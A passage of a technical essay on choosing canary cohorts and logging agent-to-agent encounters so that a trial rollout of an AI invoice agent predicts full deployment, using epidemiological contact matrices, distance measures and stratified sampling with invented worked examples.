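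Perplexity released its Comet browser in stages. It opened Comet on 9 July 2025 to subscribers on its $200-a-month plan and some people from a waiting list, on 13 August to subscribers on its $20 plan, starting in the United States, and on 2 October to everyone. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) counted the requests up to 22 October in which the agent took control of the browser or acted in another application.

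| Access from | Share of users | Share of agent requests | Requests per user (last group = 1) | Requests per user per day of access (last group = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 4.3% | 18.9% | 9 | 1.8 |
| 13 August | 28.3% | 48.5% | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 October | 67.4% | 32.7% | 1 | 1 |

Most of the ninefold difference that Yang and colleagues report comes from earlier access to Comet. The first group had up to 106 days to use it, compared with at most 21 for the last group. Dividing by the days available reduces the gap to 1.8 times for the first group and nearly eliminates it for the second.

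That correction is rough, because some early users joined late and others gave up, but another figure supports the same conclusion. Half of all agent requests came after 2 October. The last group made 32.7% of the total, all of it in that period, so the two earlier groups made about 17% of the total in the same period. Those two groups were a third of the users and made about a third of the requests in those three weeks. The first group alone may still have used the agent much more heavily, and a canary of Comet would have contained almost nobody else for the first five weeks.

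*On Heavy-user Bias* is a different problem, and it can arise even when nobody volunteers. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing*, give the example of a website with 100 people who visit every day and 100 who visit on half of all days. A test that lasts one day will include about 150 people, of whom two thirds are heavy users, although heavy users are only half of the population. In general, someone who visits on any given day with probability $p$ appears in a test of $k$ days with probability

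$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

A person who visits one day in thirty has a 21% chance of appearing in a one-week test and a 61% chance in a four-week test. When a product has many very light users, each doubling of the test's length cuts the bias by only about half.

Whether this matters for a canary depends on what the team counts. In the website example, heavy users make two thirds of the visits both on the first day and over a whole year. So if the team assigns users at random and measures failures per encounter, heavy users already have their correct weight. The bias appears when the team averages over users, for example by reporting the share of people who had at least one failure.

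Counting encounters doesn't help if heavy users are also more likely to volunteer. In an invented example, a developer has ten tenants who are heavy users, with 100 encounters a week each, and 90 who are light users, with five each. Heavy users account for 69% of all encounters. If three heavy and nine light tenants opt in, heavy users account for 87% of the canary's encounters.

Suppose also that 80% of the heavy tenants' encounters are with agents from the same vendor, against 30% for the light tenants. With the bakery example's failure rates of 1% for same-vendor encounters and 5% for others, the agent fails 2.1% of the time in the canary and 2.4% in full deployment. The error is fairly small because heavy users dominate full deployment as well. It would be bigger only if the volunteers' counterparts differed from those of other tenants with the same amount of use.

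That could easily happen with business customers. A tenant that signs up for an early version probably has an administrator who follows new releases and has already connected the agent to a list of approved suppliers and systems. Its agent would then deal mostly with partners whose software the developer knows, while a less organised tenant's agent would get emails from unfamiliar suppliers. I know of no figures that test this. Yang and colleagues excluded business accounts from their data, and the Codex study shows only that most business customers' use of skills is still far from OpenAI's.

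Experienced users may also do better at the same task. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, Anthropic's March Economic Index report (2026) found that people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded more often than newer users. The difference remained after Anthropic controlled for the type of task, the model, the country and the use case. Perhaps people learn to give better instructions, or perhaps those who get poor results leave. Either way, a canary of mostly long-standing customers could have the right share of disputed invoices and still understate the failure rate within that cell.

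Users' occupations affect the tasks they give an agent. In Comet, 43.3% of students' agent requests were about learning and research, compared with only 12.1% for people in marketing and sales. The June edition of the Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) covered about 9,700 survey respondents who used Claude often enough for Anthropic to study their sessions. Around 30% of them worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of employed people in the United States, so this group would be an unrepresentative first cohort for an agent meant for the wider workforce. Job titles are not a reliable substitute for task records, though. Managers made up 23% of the respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions.

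An agent's novelty can also skew the task mix. Comet users' requests shifted over time from travel and media towards productivity, learning and careers. A short trial among people who have never used an agent might therefore include too many travel requests compared with later use. This would matter less for a new version released to existing users, who already know what they want to use it for.

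The product that volunteers use also matters. Anthropic found that the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in its chat and Cowork products, but the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. A developer that recruits from the coding product would see much less human correction, even for the same kind of output. In a similar example from Eclipse LMOS, a team can release a customer support agent to web users first and adjust it for telephone callers later. The team can't learn from the web release how the agent handles callers who mumble.

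### Regions

Releasing to one region is simple to arrange, and it limits a fault to one set of servers, one support team and perhaps one legal system. If the developer picks a region where it has few customers, few people will notice a failure. But people in a small market may not use the agent for the same mix of tasks as people in a large one. In its Economic Index report of September 2025, Anthropic found that countries where fewer people use Claude tended to use it more for coding. Coding made up over half of use in India, compared with about a third worldwide. In Brazil, people used Claude for translation and language learning about six times as much as the global average.

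Differences within a country can matter too. Use in the United States reflected local industries, with more IT work in California and more financial services in Florida. These figures are now a year old and cover Claude in general rather than agents that negotiate or pay bills. They are good evidence that regions differ, but a team shouldn't use them as its target mix.

Timing can change the task mix just as much. Anthropic found that personal use rose from around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, with the biggest shift in high-income countries. On 14 April 2026, the day before the US tax filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A week-long US canary in mid-April would therefore give a tax agent many tasks, but mostly from people in a hurry.

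Working hours probably affect counterparts as well, though I know of no data on this. When an agent in Sydney writes to a British supplier at ten in the morning, it is the middle of the night in Britain. A billing agent may reply at once, but a human bookkeeper will not. If the team counts only disputes settled the same day, its canary will overrepresent agents among its counterparts.

Local language and law can have less obvious effects. A supplier's agent that works well in English may do badly in Portuguese, and the failure will look like a fault in the new version. A country might also require agents to identify themselves. Since such labels can affect how much a model follows its peers, the same two agents could behave differently in different countries.

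The closest data on local platforms come from Yang and colleagues, who recorded the websites where Comet's agent worked. The five most popular sites accounted for 97% of music requests and 96% of professional networking requests, but only 35% of requests about shopping for services and 28% of those about managing accounts. A small cohort could cover most of the sites used for music if people in the region use the same five. Many of the other sites used for account management are probably local. A website determines which counterparts an agent can reach, including sellers, customers and automated services.

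An invented example shows how a vendor's market share affects the failure rate. Suppose the vendor of the bakery's agent also supplies 60% of billing agents in one region and 20% in another. If the bakeries in each region deal only with local agents, the new version will fail 2.6% of the time in the first region and 4.2% in the second. If the regions trade with each other, and 30% of the first region's encounters are with agents in the second, the first region's share of same-vendor encounters falls to 48% and its failure rate rises to 3.1%. A developer that uses its own sales figures to estimate which agents its own will meet therefore also needs to know where its customers' suppliers are.

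### Signs of a skewed cohort

A team can check for many of these problems in its ordinary records. No sign in the table is proof of a problem. For example, a few large tenants may also dominate full deployment.

| Cohort | Likely skew | Sign in the records | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Too many agents from the same vendor | Few encounters with anyone outside the company | Inferred from how many staff use the product |
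| Staff | Expert users who catch mistakes | Many corrections during tasks but few failed tasks | Staff survey; effect on failures inferred |
| Staff | Familiar tools and generous permissions | Hardly any refusals or access problems from outside systems | Skill use documented; the rest inferred |
| Opt-in | Too much weight on heavy users | A few tenants supply most encounters, and a larger share than in the whole customer base | Comet data, after allowing for time of access |
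| Opt-in | Experienced users who get better results | Accounts much older than average, with fewer failures at the same task | Anthropic's usage data |
| Opt-in | Mostly approved partners | Few encounters that start with an email from an unknown sender | Inference |
| Region | Local tasks | Task shares that differ sharply from those in other regions | Anthropic's usage data |
| Region | Local platforms and vendors | A different set of leading sites or billing agents from other regions | Comet data for sites; inference for vendors |
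| Region | Unusual hours or dates | Reply times that jump at night, or a deadline during the canary | Usage data for tasks; inference for counterparts |

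## Measuring the canary's encounters against those of full deployment

Signs like these help a team decide where to look, but the team has to count encounters to measure how far a canary is from the deployment it should predict. It needs the share of encounters in each cell for both the canary and the target mix, with the cells defined the same way in both.

### What to log

Medical cohort studies are a good model for the log. Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, followed groups of AI agents the way epidemiologists follow groups of people. They recorded each agent's model, version and settings when it joined, then logged every action as it worked through a fixed series of tasks. A canary log can have the same two parts. The first records details of the tenant and its agent, only when the tenant joins or those details change. The second gives each encounter its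 own line, with at least the fields below.

| Field | Example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Counterpart type | Agent from another vendor | Fleet records, the supplier, or "unknown" |
| Model and version | Model unknown, agent version 2.3 | The same |
| Who started | The supplier | First message |
| Task type | Disputed invoice | Invoice and delivery record |
| Stakes | €1,840 | Invoice amount |
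| Permissions | May approve credits up to €500 | Settings at the start |
| Met before | Company yes, this agent version no | Earlier log entries |

The developer can record all of this without storing the messages, which is considerate to outside bookkeepers who never agreed to take part in a canary.

Task type, stakes and permissions should come from records that exist before the agent writes its first message. Suppose the new version misreads invoices and disputes correct ones. If the team classifies invoices by how the exchange went, those invoices will count as disputes, and harder tasks will seem to explain the extra failures. Classifying invoices by whether they match the delivery record keeps them in the routine group, where the rise in failures is visible.

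Recording who started an exchange is useful because the agent contacts addresses the bakery already has, while an incoming message may come from a stranger.

It can be hard to tell whether the parties have met before. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability, calls the identification of AI agents an unsolved problem, including how to decide when an agent is still the same agent. A flour mill can replace the model behind its billing agent overnight and keep the agent's name and address. The bakery has then dealt with the mill for years but never with this model. The log should therefore record separately whether the bakery has dealt with the company before and whether it has dealt with this version of the agent. It should also note whether the bakery's own agent has any memory of earlier dealings.

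### Which model is behind the counterpart

If both agents come from the same vendor, the developer can match the two sides' logs and look up the counterpart's version. For other agents, much depends on the rules the parties share. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems where one organisation governs every agent, systems where several organisations accept common rules, and open environments where nobody is in charge. A company can check its own agents' settings to see which models they use. A marketplace could require its members to disclose theirs. A developer whose agent answers email from anyone can expect many blanks in this column.

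The protocols that agents use to talk to each other don't fill those blanks. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard that lets agents from different makers find each other and exchange tasks. Each agent publishes a card about itself. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists card fields for the agent's name, version, skills and provider, among others, but none for the underlying model. This fits the protocol's purpose, since the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes it as a standard for "potentially opaque" agents. The protocol is more helpful with other parts of the log. Every message carries a role that shows whether it went from client to server or back, so the team can see who opened the exchange. Context and task IDs help the team group the messages.

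A supplier could name its model in an extension or in the free-form metadata, but the developer would have to trust the supplier. A signature on the card shows that nobody has altered the card, but it doesn't identify the model that is running. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) notes that A2A leaves decisions about identity to other protocols, and that the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, deliberately excludes identity from its scope. It also reports that only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities. The rest use shared keys or people's credentials, so a message from a bookkeeper's account may well come from an agent.

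Asking the agent which model it is isn't reliable either. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) asked each of 25 models ten times what it was, and only 8% of the answers named the exact model. All ten answers from DeepSeek-V4-Flash were GPT-4o mini.

Researchers can identify a model much more reliably from its behaviour. Yan and colleagues compared agents' answers to multiple-choice questions with each model's known preferences. Across 28 combinations of agent software and model, they identified the model 94.1% of the time from ten answers and 99.7% from thirty. But with ten answers, they recognised Claude Sonnet 5 only 67.1% of the time inside OpenClaw, apparently because that software adds a warning about untrusted content. When five of the 25 models were missing from the reference set, the method correctly flagged unknown models 89.9% of the time, at a setting meant to wrongly reject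 5% of known ones.

Yan and colleagues study this as something a hostile service might do before choosing an attack. A developer should get a supplier's agreement before trying it, and a supplier who agrees can usually name the model, so the developer would mainly use it to check that answer.

A second method suits agents that the developer can run itself. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) identified the model behind a coding agent from the way it tested its changes, recovered from failures and handled conflicting instructions. They were right 91–99% of the time among known models, but balanced accuracy fell to about 80% when the audit included unregistered models. They also needed separate reference data for each piece of agent software. The method could confirm which models are in a test panel, but a bakery couldn't use it on a mill's billing agent, because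 the bakery can't run that agent on its own computer.

Fortunately, a team can do a lot without knowing the model. It can record the supplier, the billing product and its version, and treat a new version as a new counterpart. It can ask its largest suppliers what they use, since a few of them may account for most encounters. And it can sort counterparts into same-vendor agents, other vendors' agents and people while most of the models remain unknown. (Another vendor's product may run on the same model as the developer's own, so "other vendor" doesn't guarantee different behaviour.)

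Encounters that the team can't sort should stay in their own category. If 18% of encounters are known to be with people and 10% are unknown, the true share for people is between 18% and 28%. The team can calculate its results for both figures and see whether the decision changes.

### Contact matrices

Epidemiologists had a similar problem. The spread of a disease depends on who meets whom, but for many years modellers largely assumed those patterns instead of measuring them, according to *On the evolution of the company we keep* (Mossong, 2026). The first large measurement was the POLYMOD survey, reported in *Social Contacts and Mixing Patterns Relevant to the Spread of Infectious Diseases* (Mossong, Hens and colleagues, 2008). For one day, 7,290 people in eight European countries kept a diary of everyone they touched or exchanged at least a few words with in person. They recorded 97,904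 contacts, with the other person's age and sex, the place, the duration, and how often the two usually met, including an option for people they had never met before.

Researchers turn such diaries into a contact matrix. Each row and each column is a group of people, and each entry is the average number of daily contacts that a person in the row's group has with people in the column's group. POLYMOD's matrices had high values along the diagonal, because people, especially schoolchildren and young adults, mostly met others of their own age.

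For agents, the rows can be kinds of tenant and the columns kinds of counterpart. In this invented example, a developer's invoice agent works for 1,000 bakeries, and 500 hospital kitchens will join when the new version launches. Each entry is the number of encounters per tenant per month.

| | Same vendor's agents | Other vendors' agents | People | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | 4 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
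| Hospital kitchen | 12 | 38 | 10 | 60 |

If $N_i$ is the number of tenants of kind $i$ and $m_{ij}$ is the entry for counterparts of type $j$, the share of all encounters that are with type $j$ is

$$t_j = \frac{\sum_i N_i\, m_{ij}}{\sum_i \sum_k N_i\, m_{ik}}$$

The shares are 20% for the same vendor's agents, 50% for other vendors' agents and 30% for people. The kitchens are a third of the tenants but account for 60% of the encounters.

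A contact matrix also has a built-in check, since A meets B exactly as often as B meets A. Suppose all of the bakeries' same-vendor encounters are with 200 suppliers, and these suppliers' agents log 18 encounters each with the bakeries. That makes 3,600, while the bakeries logged 4,000. Epidemiologists average the two totals because they can't match one stranger's diary to another's. Goodfellow, Quilty and colleagues (2026), in *Social contact patterns in the United Kingdom following the COVID-19 pandemic*, use

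$$\mu_{ij} = \frac{\hat\mu_{ij}\, p_i + \hat\mu_{ji}\, p_j}{2 p_i}$$

where $\hat\mu_{ij}$ is the average number of contacts that people in group $i$ reported with group $j$, and $p_i$ is that group's share of the population. Here the formula would give 3.8 encounters per bakery. A developer that has both logs can do better by matching task numbers and finding the missing 400. It should also count each encounter from one side only. If it pools both sides' logs, encounters between its own agents appear twice, and their share rises from 20% to 33%.

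The surveys also show how recording rules can distort a comparison. In POLYMOD, people in Germany, Finland and the Netherlands left their professional contacts out of the diary if they had more than ten a day, and in Belgium the limit was 20. Germans reported 7.95 contacts a day and Italians 19.77, but Mossong and colleagues warn that such differences are hard to interpret. If a developer logged its canary in detail and the rest of the fleet through a summary, the two would be hard to compare for the same reason. Dropping short exchanges to save space could also distort the comparison. About 75% of POLYMOD's first-time contacts lasted less than 15 minutes, while about 70% of daily contacts lasted more than an hour. If agents' encounters are similar, the exchanges missing from the log would mostly be those with strangers.

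Bulk contacts need a separate rule. In the survey by Goodfellow and colleagues, 13,238 people reported 50,665 individual contacts and 75,006 contacts in large groups, with much less detail about the groups. The researchers left the group contacts out of their matrices for ethnicity and occupation. An agent that emails the same reminder to 400 suppliers creates a similar problem, and a sensible rule is to count an encounter only once somebody replies.

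They also filled in the occupational class of the 9.5% of contacts for whom it was unknown. They did this at random, using the known contacts of participants in the same class, and repeated it 1,000 times to carry the uncertainty through to the result. A developer could do the same with unknown counterparts, but only if they resemble the known ones. That is doubtful when the unknown ones are suppliers that don't answer questions about their software.

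### The invoice agent's shares

Dividing the launch mix into routine and disputed invoices gives six cells. The canary in this example consists of tenants that opted in, and its shares differ considerably. All the figures are invented, and the team wouldn't know the failure rates in advance.

| Cell | Target share | Canary share | Difference (points) | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-vendor agent, routine | 15% | 50% | +35 | 1% |
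| Same-vendor agent, disputed | 5% | 10% | +5 | 2% |
| Other-vendor agent, routine | 30% | 10% | −20 | 2% |
| Other-vendor agent, disputed | 20% | 2% | −18 | 10% |
| Human, routine | 20% | 25% | +5 | 1% |
| Human, disputed | 10% | 3% | −7 | 4% |

The simplest summary is $D$, half the sum of the absolute differences, which statisticians call the total variation distance:

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.35 + 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.18 + 0.05 + 0.07) = 0.45$$

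So 45% of the canary's encounters would have to move to other cells to match the target. Failure rates differ by up to 9 points between cells, so by the earlier bound, the overall rate could be off by up to about 4 points. Reweighting can reduce this error.

Some distance is due to chance. If the team drew 500 encounters at random from the target mix, $D$ would still average about 0.04, and with 50 encounters, about 0.12. A value of 0.45 is far above both averages.

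$D$ weights all cells equally, so the team should also look at the individual differences. The largest is the 35-point excess of routine invoices with same-vendor agents. The 18-point shortage of disputes with other vendors' agents probably matters more, because the new version fails in 10% of those disputes.

These shares are based on encounter counts and would differ if measured in other units. Suppose a disputed invoice takes the agent 12 actions and a routine one takes three, and each tenant has 20 encounters a month. Disputes with other vendors' agents would then make up the following shares.

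| Unit | Canary | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 2% | 20% |
| Actions | 6% | 39% |
| Tenants with at least one such dispute in a month | 33% | 99% |

The last row assumes every tenant has the same mix, so the real figures would be lower. Even so, a report that a third of the canary's tenants had dealt with such a dispute would sound reassuring, although only one encounter in 50 involved one. Jiang and Colditz found a similar gap in real data. Their agents opened files they didn't need in 23% of tasks, but 55% of the agents did so at least once.

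The unit the team counts should match how the harm occurs. *Relevance of social contact definitions for use in infectious disease transmission modeling*, a review of contact surveys, argues that a definition of contact is useful only if it fits how the infection passes between people. If the harm is a wrong settlement, the team should count encounters. If any single tool call could leak a supplier's bank details, it should count actions. Counting users makes sense for questions about users, such as how many tenants will complain. The team should use the same unit for the shares and the failure rates.

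### Which deployment the canary should predict

The easiest target is the mix in today's production traffic, and it is the right one for an upgrade that keeps the same tenants, tasks and permissions and reaches everyone within a few weeks. The team can measure this mix by adding the encounter log to the old version before the canary starts. A random sample of 2,000 encounters would estimate a 20% share to within about 1.8 percentage points, though the margin would be wider if many of the encounters involved the same few suppliers. The sample should cover the same part of the month as the rollout, since month-end invoices may be different.

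If the launch will bring new tenants or new tasks, the team has to compare the canary with an estimate of the mix at launch rather than with today's traffic. With only the bakeries, 30% of encounters are with other vendors' agents, and that share rises to 50% once the kitchens join. Epidemiologists make similar estimates for places that lack good surveys. *Projecting social contact matrices in 152 countries* did so by combining contact surveys with demographic data. A developer can similarly combine its contact matrix with a sales forecast.

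The assumed number of encounters per kitchen may be a weaker part of the estimate than the sales forecast. If only 250 kitchens join instead of 500, the share of encounters with other vendors' agents falls from 50% to 44%. If all 500 join but each has 19 encounters with such agents instead of 38, the share falls to 38%. The developer would therefore learn more from a few kitchens' invoices for one month than from a better sales forecast.

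A launch mix can also go out of date as other companies adapt. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies and reported that in mid-2026 businesses rarely connected agents to each other by design, but consumers' agents were starting to use customer services. Suppliers may replace bookkeepers with agents, and the new version may change who deals with whom as it spreads. Contact between people has changed a lot too. Goodfellow and colleagues found an average of 9.1 contacts a day in the UK, which Mossong puts at 20% below the 2006 level but 40% above that of late 2022.

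Nobody can measure a future mix, so the team should treat this target as a set of scenarios. If half of the human encounters in the invoice example become encounters with other vendors' agents, the target shares become 15, 5, 40, 25, 10 and 5%, and the canary's distance from them grows from 0.45 to 0.55. Future scenarios are the right target for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as letting the agent pay disputed invoices without approval under a three-year contract. For the launch itself, the team should give priority to the launch mix, because it can run another canary when conditions change.

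### Choosing cells and checking coverage

Making a cell for every combination in the log would leave too few encounters in each. Three types of counterpart, two types of task, three levels of stakes, two possible initiators and two possibilities for whether the parties have met make 72 cells. With 500 encounters, the average cell would have about seven. If all 72 cells were equally common, chance alone would produce a $D$ of about 0.15.

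Cells that are too coarse hide real differences. If the invoice team sorted encounters only by task, 85% of the canary's encounters would be routine, compared with 65% in the target, and $D$ would be just 0.20. Merging cells can lower $D$ but never raise it, so a small $D$ calculated from a few broad cells is weak evidence of a good match.

Splitting a cell is worthwhile if failure rates differ between the two parts and the canary probably has the wrong balance of them. Suppose the new version fails in 5% of disputes with large suppliers' agents and 15% of those with small suppliers' agents, and the target has equal numbers of each. The cell's failure rate is then 10%. If 80% of the canary's disputes in this cell are with large suppliers, its measured rate will be 7%. Because the cell is a fifth of the target, this error lowers the estimated overall rate by 0.6 percentage points.

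The crossed test gives the team an early idea of which failure rates differ. The team should then define its cells before it sees the canary's results, because otherwise it may keep merging cells until a high failure rate no longer shows. Small cells may need to be merged, and Goodfellow and colleagues combined two small ethnic groups for some of their calculations. But cells should be merged only if their failure rates are similar. Merging the invoice agent's two other-vendor cells would give a larger number of encounters and a failure rate of 3.3%, but the same two cells fail 5.2% of the time at the target's proportions.

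Once the cells are fixed, the team can calculate the coverage, which is the share of the target mix in cells where the canary had encounters:

$$\text{coverage} = \sum_{c\,:\,n_c > 0} t_c$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of canary encounters in cell $c$. The invoice canary had encounters in all six cells, so its coverage is 100%. But if it had 500 encounters in total, only ten were disputes with other vendors' agents. If the true failure rate were 10%, all ten would succeed 35% of the time. A team that saw ten successes could rule out only failure rates above about 26%, in a cell that makes up a fifth of the deployment. The team would know even less if all ten disputes were with just two suppliers.

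A stricter version of coverage counts only cells with a minimum number of encounters, such as 30. If a cell has 30 encounters and no failures, the team can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 10%. With this minimum, the invoice canary's coverage falls from 100% to 70%, because neither kind of dispute with counterparts other than the vendor's own agents has enough encounters. Ruling out a failure rate of 5% at the same confidence takes 59 encounters without a failure. Disputes with other vendors' agents make up 2% of the canary's encounters, so the team would need about 2,950 encounters in total to get 59 of them. A cohort with the target's 20% share would need about 295.

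## Choosing a cohort for the encounters it will produce

A team can bring its cohort closer to the target mix through stratified selection. It divides the possible members into groups, called strata, and chooses from each so that the whole cohort matches the target. Education researchers have worked out how to do this with schools. For agents, the main change is that the strata should be based on a tenant's encounters rather than its size or sector.

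### What trials in schools and at electricity companies found

Schools can refuse to take part in a trial, so researchers rarely get a random sample. Tipton (2014), in *Stratified Sampling Using Cluster Analysis*, cites a count of 273 social experiments, only seven of which chose their sites at random. Her alternative starts with a list of every school the result should apply to, and data on anything that might change how well the programme works. A clustering algorithm sorts the schools into strata so that those in the same stratum are as alike as possible. Each stratum gets places in the trial in proportion to its size. Within each stratum, the researcher ranks the schools by how close they are to its average and invites the closest first, moving down the list after each refusal.

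Tipton tried this on a finished trial of a mathematics programme in Texas, using 26 variables to sort 1,713 schools into nine strata. The original researchers had tried to recruit a varied set of 73 schools but had no formal method. They took 15 schools from a stratum that should have supplied 10, and none from a stratum that should have supplied three. The schools in the unsampled stratum were very small, and 86% of their students were at risk, compared with 43% across the state.

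In the original sample, the worst-matched variable's average differed from the state's by 70%. Tipton's method would have cut that to 25%, or to 30% if the first 50 schools in every stratum had refused. But this compares only the schools' characteristics, so it doesn't prove that her sample would have predicted the programme's results better. Schools that refuse may also differ in ways the 26 variables don't measure.

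*Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) tested whether early trials of a programme could predict the results of later ones. The company Opower sent households letters that compared their electricity use with their neighbours' and suggested ways to save. It ran 111 randomised trials of the letters with 58 electricity companies and 8.6 million households. Allcott used the first ten trials, with about 508,000 households, to predict the average saving in the next 101. His two methods adjusted for differences between households, such as house size and electric heating, and predicted savings of 1.67% and 1.92%. The actual average was 1.26%.

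The early trials were accurate about their own households but overestimated the effect in later ones, because the companies that joined first tended to have richer and more environmentalist customers, who responded more to the letters. Many companies also started with their heaviest users, who had more to save. The company characteristics that Allcott could measure explained just under a third of the decline from earlier to later trials, so a sample matched on those characteristics would probably still have overestimated the later effect.

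Random choice protects against differences that nobody has measured. Allcott found that a fairly small random sample of the 111 sites predicted the overall average better than the sites that had actually gone first. Stratifying the sample by customers' income and environmentalism reduced the error by only about another 6.5%, and only with fewer than 14 sites. A team that stratifies its canary should therefore still choose tenants at random within each stratum instead of picking the friendliest.

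Other studies disagree about how well random choice works. *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity* (Gechter, Hirano and colleagues, 2024) used a detailed economic model to choose sites for trials of mobile money in South Asia, and found that policies based on randomly chosen sites did much worse. In *AExGym* (2024), a set of test problems for experimental design, random choice did better than an optimal design at predicting whether a programme would help or harm at new sites. A design based on a model needs a good model, and a team with a new agent doesn't yet know much about which suppliers will cause trouble, so random choice within strata is a sensible default.

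### Defining strata by encounters

Online experiments already use stratified sampling. For example, *Optimal Multi-way Decision Trees for Stratified Sampling in Online Controlled Experiments* (2026) tests its method on customer-purchase data with 50,000 units. But strata based on customers' characteristics won't separate two groups of similar bakeries whose suppliers use different billing agents. The team should instead use the old version's log to describe each tenant by its number of encounters a month and the share of them in each cell.

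Tipton's ranking then works with little change. The distance of tenant $i$ from the average of its stratum is

$$d_i = \sqrt{\sum_c w_c\,(s_{ic} - \bar s_c)^2}$$

where $s_{ic}$ is the share of the tenant's encounters in cell $c$, $\bar s_c$ is the stratum's average share, and $w_c$ is the weight the team gives that cell. The crossed test can guide the weights. If the new version does worst in disputes with other vendors' agents, a mismatch there should count for more. To add the random choice, the team can draw from the tenants near the top of each list.

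One month of records may be too little for a small tenant. If a bakery has 20 encounters a month and 35% of its invoices lead to disputes in the long run, its monthly figure will fall outside 25% to 45% about a quarter of the time. A team that picks the bakeries with the most disputes in March will therefore usually see fewer from them in April. New customers, such as the hospital kitchens, have no log. The team can ask them for a list of suppliers or run the old version for them for a few weeks first.

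The example below uses invented numbers and covers only the type of counterpart. The team has three pools of tenants and wants to match the target in the last row.

| Share of encounters | Same vendor's agents | Other vendors' agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool A (staff) | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Pool B | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Pool C | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Target | 20% | 50% | 30% |

The canary matches the target exactly when a third of its encounters come from pool B and two thirds from pool C. If a fraction $b$ comes from pool B and the rest from pool C, the share with the same vendor's agents is 40$b$ + 10(1 − $b$) percent, which is 20% when $b$ is one third. At that fraction, the share with other vendors' agents is 30 × 1/3 + 60 × 2/3 = 50%. The share with people is 30% in both pools, so it is 30% in any mix of them.

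These fractions refer to encounters, not tenants. If each tenant in pool B has 60 encounters a month and each tenant in pool C has 20, the team needs six C tenants for every B tenant. If it recruited two C tenants for every B tenant, 60% of the encounters would come from B and the mix would be 28/42/30.

Now suppose that company policy requires 20% of the canary's encounters to come from staff, since their failures are easier to stop. If $b$ of the encounters come from B and 0.8 − $b$ from C, the mix in percent is

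$$(24 + 30b,\;\; 50 - 30b,\;\; 26)$$

Any encounters from B move the first two numbers further from the target, so the closest mix takes all of the remaining 80% from C. This gives 24/50/26, whose distance $D$ from the target is 0.04, close enough for most purposes. The team could also run the staff trial first and calculate its results separately, so that the customers' part of the canary could match the target exactly.

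With more pools and cells, a computer can find the fractions $w_k$ that minimise

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c \Big|\,t_c - \sum_k w_k\, s_{kc}\Big|, \qquad w_k \ge 0,\;\; \sum_k w_k = 1$$

where $s_{kc}$ is the share of cell $c$ in pool $k$. No choice of fractions can produce a mix that lies outside the range of the pools. If half of the people in the target give way to other vendors' agents, the target becomes 20/65/15. Since people make up 30% of encounters in both B and C, no combination of the two gets closer than 0.15. To do better, the team has to find tenants who deal with fewer people. *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) proposes a formal version of this kind of planning, in which researchers name the change they worry about and choose sites that protect against the worst case.

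A cohort can match the target's counterpart mix but not its task mix. The invoice agent's target in the previous section also had these counterpart shares, and 35% of its encounters were disputes. Suppose the new cohort has the same counterpart shares, but only 10% of encounters with each type of counterpart are disputes. With the failure rates from that section, the agent fails 2.0% of the time in the canary and 3.5% in full deployment. $D$ is zero if the team counts only counterparts, but 0.25 across all six cells. The team should therefore match the shares of all six cells whenever it has enough tenants to choose from.

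Once the team has chosen the tenants, it can randomly assign half of them to the new version and leave the other half on the old one. Both halves then come from the same selection, which makes the comparison between versions fair.

### How many encounters a cell needs

Even a cohort with the right shares can be too small. If the true failure rate in a cell is $p$, then $n$ independent encounters will all succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ for which this probability is 5%:

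$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule, for $n$ above 30, to surgeons who reported series of operations without a death or complication. If an agent completes 300 encounters without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%.

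To get 300 encounters in the cell, the team needs 15,000 encounters in total if the cell makes up 2% of the canary's traffic, or 1,500 if it makes up 20%. At 20 encounters per tenant a month, a one-month canary would need 750 tenants in the first case and 75 in the second.

Three hundred encounters is a minimum, and a good agent may well need more. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 encounters without a failure. One failure raises the upper bound to about 1.6%, and the team would then need about 475 encounters in total, with no further failures, to bring it back down to 1%.

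The rule also assumes that the encounters are independent. Suppose the 300 disputes are with only six suppliers' agents, 50 with each, and the results with any one agent have a correlation of 0.1. By a standard formula from survey statistics, the number of encounters must be divided by 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9. The 300 disputes then count as about 51 independent ones, and the upper bound is nearly 6%. Adding suppliers would help much more than adding disputes with the same six.

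### Filling the cells that a cohort misses

If no available group of tenants has enough encounters in a cell, the team can set a quota for it and keep recruiting until the cell has, say, 300. But the easiest encounters to find will fill the quota first, and they may all come from a few large wholesalers that argue about every delivery, with none from small suppliers with old software. A limit of ten encounters per supplier would reduce this problem. A quota also makes a rare cell more common than it will be in deployment, so the team can use the cell's failure rate but not the canary's overall average.

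A faster way to fill a cell is to send only the chosen type of task to the new version. Suppose 10,000 of the fleet's 50,000 monthly encounters are disputes with other vendors' agents. The team could route a random 3% of those disputes to the new version and collect its 300 encounters within a month, without exposing routine invoices to that version. It has to assign each case to a version before the agent's first message and keep it there until the case ends.

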